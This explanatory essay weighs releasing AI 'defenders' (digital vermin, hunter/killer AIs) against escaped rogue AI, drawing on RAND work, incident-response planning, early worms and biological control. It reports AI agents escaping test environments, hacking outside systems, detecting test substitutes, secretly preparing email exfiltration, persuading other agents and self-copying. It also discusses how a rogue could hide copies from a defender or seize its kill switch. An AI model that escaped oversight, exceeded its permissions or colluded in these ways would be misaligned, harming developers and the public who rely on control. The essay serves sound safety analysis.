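Some researchers have proposed fighting an escaped AI system with another AI, much as entomologists fight an invasive insect with its natural enemy. A rogue AI is a system that acts outside its developers' and users' intentions and outside human control. An AI defender is a system built to find, contain or remove one. There is no public record of anyone releasing an AI defender that spreads by itself, so the case for releasing one depends on argument, on evidence from a few much simpler programs and, perhaps, on the record of biological control.

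### What AI agents have done so far

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that the agents found a flaw in an internal software service and used it to reach the internet. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July. The agents reached outside computers, but their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's machines.

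AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes a later incident in which about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of another research organisation, Epoch AI, on 20 October. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but had never run them. *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (Coleman, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

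None of these accounts describes a model that copied itself elsewhere and kept running without its developer. Sourbut (2026) wrote in October, in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, that AI agents had already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical. No self-sustaining population of escaped AI systems was publicly known by late November 2026. This is only moderately reassuring, since OpenAI noticed the July attack only six days after it ended. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) also cites research in which AI systems copied themselves without permission.

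### Programs released to remove other programs

The nearest precedents are much simpler programs. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a short message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson is usually credited with Reaper, which followed Creeper across the network and deleted it. Neither program is known to have done serious damage, but the ARPANET was tiny and Creeper had no defense against deletion.

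The Welchia worm did far more harm. In August 2003, another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already published a patch. About a week later, somebody released Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install the patch and restarted the machine. It scanned for new computers so heavily that its traffic clogged whole networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy. Its unknown author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but most of the disruption came within days of its release.

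Hajime appeared in 2016, when Mirai was taking over poorly secured cameras and routers so its operators could flood websites with traffic. Hajime entered the same kinds of devices, often by trying default passwords, and closed some of the network connections that Mirai used. It blocked new infections more than it removed old ones, and the protection disappeared when the device restarted. Researchers found no attack function in Hajime and no serious damage from it. Still, its anonymous author could send new code to many other people's devices, and the owners had no way to know what that code would do.

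It is hard to say how much Welchia or Hajime reduced its target, because people were also patching and replacing devices at the time. But Welchia shows that a program can delete the right target and still do a lot of damage through the way it spreads.

### Digital vermin and the hunter/killer

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered two kinds of AI defender for RAND, an American research organisation. He covered only the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He also considered only responses that the United States could launch alone and at short notice.

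The other two options Vermeer examined are very unattractive. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics, but it would take about 150 explosions to affect a tenth of the world's land strongly enough. The explosions would also wreck power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake them for an attack. Shutting down the internet would be extremely difficult and could contain the rogue AI but not eliminate it. Vermeer thinks AI defenders are more likely to work than either option, though he calls them highly speculative.

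One of Vermeer's proposals is digital vermin, an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer compares this to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. His other proposal is a hunter/killer AI, which would search infected computers for the rogue AI and delete it.

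| Requirement | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Enter new systems and stay there | Enter new systems and stay there |
| Ability to fight the rogue | Change their own code to suit new computers and compete for processing power | Disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts |
| Human control | A kill switch, desirable but optional | Stay under human control or reliably share human aims |

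Vermeer expects the hacking skills to be available, because a rogue AI this dangerous would presumably have them already. He is less sure that digital vermin could compete with such an AI. A capable rogue AI might learn to remove the vermin, or might already have secured its computers against them.

A kill switch would let people stop the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer therefore treats it as optional, and adds that stopping the rogue AI could matter more than recovering afterwards. Without a switch, the vermin could become a permanent population of self-modifying programs that waste computing power.

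Vermeer's main doubt is whether the hunter/killer can be both effective and controlled. A hunter that has to wait for human permission may be defeated by a rogue that doesn't, but if the hunter is as independent as the rogue, people may lose control of it too. Vermeer describes both proposals as tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no ability to act independently. A hunter that needed as much independence as the rogue would no longer fit that description.

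The hunter might have much more computing power than the rogue. A rogue would probably have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while people could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restraints, if more computing power makes an AI more capable. The argument is strongest soon after an escape, before the rogue has taken over much hardware. But defenders can't be sure of keeping control of their data centres. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents in the July incident also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

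### When to use a hunter

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026), who peer reviewed Vermeer's paper, takes the idea of a hunter/killer AI seriously but would use it at a different stage. He thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI.

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a rogue AI into containment and neutralisation. Containment stops the rogue from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes it before people restore those services, since otherwise it could start again. A hunter AI can't cut off a rogue's power or network as quickly as people can, so he thinks it would be more useful for neutralisation. Vermeer's example reverses this order, with AI defenders used first and an internet shutdown afterwards.

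Gruetzemacher's order also seems safer, for a reason he does not give. Once people had divided a network into isolated parts, they could use a hunter in one part at a time, and if it malfunctioned, the damage might stay there. But somebody would have to install the hunter in each part, which could be very slow.

It would also be hard to know when a hostile AI was gone, because it might leave dormant copies that restart when people relax containment. According to Gruetzemacher, the only sure way to prevent this is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. Replacing the affected computers and networks would be almost as sure. He doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had been enormous.

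One of his scenarios resembles a biological invasion much more than the others do. In it, a swarm of modestly capable agents copies itself across cloud services and consumer devices, and is hard to eradicate because it is in so many places. The comparison with pests is much weaker for a single, highly capable AI that has embedded itself in critical infrastructure and is planning against the people trying to remove it.

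### Whether imperfect control selects for escape

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* about AI systems that can evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that any imperfect attempt to control such systems' reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help them escape. Similarly, antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply.

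An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a rogue AI has a million copies, and ten of them happen to differ in a way that hides them from a defender. In each round, the defender deletes 99% of the copies it can detect.

| Rounds of deletion | Detectable copies | Hidden copies | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
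| 2 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

After three rounds, the defender can no longer find most of the remaining copies. If all the survivors multiplied at the same rate between rounds, there would be more copies, but the share the defender can't find would be the same.

Imperfect control can still help in this example. Without regrowth, only 11 of the million copies are left, and a smaller population has fewer chances to produce new variants. People could also use the time gained to improve the defender. The danger is greatest if the hidden copies can multiply again before anyone notices them.

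The *PNAS* paper's main recommendation is prevention, with complete and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. According to its abstract, quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, regulation is essential to avoid a harmful arms race.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is further off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (a version of which appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026), he argues that today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to keep and copy. He accepts that if AI systems did reproduce in the wild, attempts to eradicate them would favour the ones hardest to remove. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

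The comparison with computer viruses is useful but may be too reassuring. People write most viruses, so defenders are usually competing with human programmers rather than software that improves itself. Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But avoiding extinction is a low standard of safety, since the American chestnut survived a blight that killed almost every mature tree.

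In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even AI systems bred under human control could be dangerous, because people can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that animal breeders also selected for visible traits without understanding the genetics. This is true, but misjudging a dog did not risk a catastrophe.

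Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He also expects that people will need docile AIs to hunt down feral ones. The ban would presumably cover digital vermin, which would copy themselves and change their own code, and any hunter that spread by itself. Boudry's two positions are consistent if he means docile AIs that people install and supervise.

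### Defenders on consenting networks

The owner of a computer installs antivirus software and can remove it. An AI defender could similarly watch a company's network, isolate suspicious programs and delete them, without being able to copy itself to anyone else's computers.

Gruetzemacher's plan includes both kinds of defender. He lists "countermeasure AI" among his mildest responses, which affect no more than a single data centre, but puts Vermeer's tools in a more drastic class. For accidents in which no AI is deliberately resisting control, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers, such as switches that disconnect AI systems if something goes wrong and limits on how fast they can make decisions. If a circuit-breaker itself fails, he wants it to disconnect the system by default.

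Vermeer also sees advantages in planning before a crisis with other countries and organisations, which could then respond locally and nationally instead of relying on one global action by the United States. Cooperation would also reduce legal and diplomatic problems. Gruetzemacher notes that fighting a rogue AI that had spread across borders would require either coordinating with other nations or violating their sovereignty.

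A defender of this kind is more like the wasps growers buy for a greenhouse than a species introduced permanently, because the network's owner can switch it off. The owner can also choose when to restart important machines, which Welchia's victims could not do.

The obvious weakness is that many owners would not take part. Mirai spread through cameras and routers that their owners rarely checked, and a rogue AI could hide in similar places. Models of refuges in biological control suggest how serious this could be. Suppose 100 new copies of the rogue replace each existing one between searches, and 1% of them are on computers the defenders can't enter. Even if the defenders delete all the rest, an average of one copy survives for each copy in the previous round (100 × 0.01), so the population does not shrink. If only two new copies replaced each one, half would have to be out of reach for the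 population to persist.

Real copying would slow down as the rogue ran out of suitable computers, but the calculation still suggests that voluntary defence would need very wide coverage against a rogue that copies itself quickly. Networks could partly make up for gaps in coverage by blocking traffic from unprotected devices, without anyone having to break into them.

### What carries over from biological control

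Neither Vermeer nor Gruetzemacher compares AI defenders with particular insects or viruses that people have released. The comparisons below are inferences from the biological record, and nobody has tested them on AI systems.

Narrow targeting is probably the most useful requirement to borrow from biological control. Digital vermin fail it badly, because they could live on any computer, even without the rogue there. Like the rosy wolfsnail, which had other prey to live on, they could remain common on hospital and bank computers after the rogue had become rare or disappeared.

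A hunter/killer could be more selective, but only if it could reliably recognise its target. If the rogue were a copy of a commercial model, a hunter that recognised the model's weights might also delete the rogue's closest relatives, the legitimate copies that customers use. A hunter that looked for suspicious behaviour might attack ordinary software or other defenders. Gruetzemacher warns that people may not be able to identify the rogue or the equipment it depends on, in which case they might have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately.

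A specialist such as the vedalia beetle starves once its target is scarce. An AI defender doesn't need its target to survive, so it would remain after deleting the last escaped system unless its designers gave it a limit, such as the expiry date in the Welchia worm. A defender that could change its own code might lose that limit. If even one copy did, it would keep running after the others expired and could multiply.

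Designers could instead make each hunter shut down after a period without finding the rogue. This would imitate a specialist's dependence on its prey, but it would make eradication less likely, since the hunters might all shut down while dormant copies of the rogue remained. It might be better to run the hunters only in data centres that people control, so that people could cut off their computing power, but the hunters would then lose some of the reach that Vermeer thinks they need.

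Testing before release would be easier in some ways than it is with insects. Developers could run a defender thousands of times on copies of common computer systems, while an entomologist may wait months for one generation of beetles. But most of the unpredicted attacks by agents released against weeds were on plants that nobody had tested. The internet contains far more kinds of devices than any laboratory could hold, including old medical and industrial equipment that may fail when a program only searches it. Tests that checked only whether Welchia deleted the right files would have missed the network traffic that caused most of the damage.

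Developers would also need to test the defender against something like a real rogue AI, which is dangerous because the rogue could escape. The July attack began in an environment that OpenAI thought was isolated. A rogue might also behave differently in a test than it would outside one. According to AndreyEx, when researchers moved the agents in the October incident to a local copy of Epoch AI's website, some recognised the substitution and found the real server.

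All this would take time, so most of the testing would have to happen before an emergency. Governments have begun to consider such emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An exercise like this can show who would have to authorise a defender, but it can't test whether the defender would work.

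Targets can adapt to biological control agents, though many have not. Control of the Argentine stem weevil began to weaken after about 14 generations, or seven years. A program might make 14 generations of copies in a day, but the copies are normally identical, so selection would have little variation to act on unless the rogue changed its own code. A rogue AI that could do so might adapt much faster than any insect, because it could redesign itself deliberately and pass on what it had learned, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out.

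This is also a reason to be careful about using one defender everywhere. A rogue that learned to evade a widely used defender could do so on every network at once, much as uniform pastures may have helped the weevil. Using several different defenders would make that harder, but they might interfere with each other or mistake each other for the rogue.

People would need to plan for a released defender as if it might be permanent, even if they had designed it to be temporary. Software seems easier to recall than an established insect, since people can send a command to every copy or patch the flaw it uses to spread, but they could miss copies in backups or on computers that were switched off or disconnected. A kill switch is the most convenient way to recall a defender, but also the most dangerous, because a rogue AI could use it too.

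### Where the comparison fails

A rogue AI has no natural enemies to import, so developers would have to build a defender. The vedalia beetle had already worked in New Zealand before its wide release in California, but developers would have no such evidence about a defender they had just built. They might, however, know their target much better than entomologists knew theirs, particularly if the rogue AI came from their own laboratory and they still had its weights.

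People can also switch off or patch computers, whereas nobody in 1889 could make every orange tree in California immune to the scale insect. A patch closes the route a rogue AI uses without leaving another self-spreading program behind. For the swarm of modest agents that Gruetzemacher describes, rapid patching and disconnection seem a better first response than releasing an AI defender. But a capable rogue might find new flaws faster than people could repair them, and a long power cut could endanger far more people than a weak rogue would.

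The most worrying difference is that a rogue AI can plan against its defender. The cottony cushion scale could not study the vedalia beetle and redesign itself. A rogue AI might capture a copy of the defender, learn how it recognises its target, and use the defender's hacking methods against other computers. Releasing a powerful defender could therefore make the rogue AI stronger, even if the defender never went out of control.

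A rogue AI might even recruit a defender. AND Magazine reports that some of the agents in the July incident persuaded others to end their own runs to gather information for the group. Those agents were working on similar tasks, so the incident does not show that a rogue could persuade a defender trained to remove it. But it suggests that developers should test for this, especially if the defender and the rogue are based on the same model.

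Finally, reducing escaped AIs to low numbers may not be enough. A few mealybugs on a cassava plant do little harm, but a single copy of a capable AI might do as much damage as a thousand, and could make more copies once people stopped looking. If the escaped AIs were a large swarm of weak agents, people might be able to live with a small remaining population, much as they live with today's cybercrime, which Sourbut describes as extremely expensive but largely manageable.

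Long-term suppression therefore seems best suited to rogue AIs that are individually weak. Patches and supervised defenders are also most likely to be enough against these AIs, so the risk of releasing a self-spreading hunter would be hardest to justify. The risk might be worth taking in Vermeer's extreme scenario, but the hunter would have to eradicate the rogue, and biological control seldom eradicates a pest.
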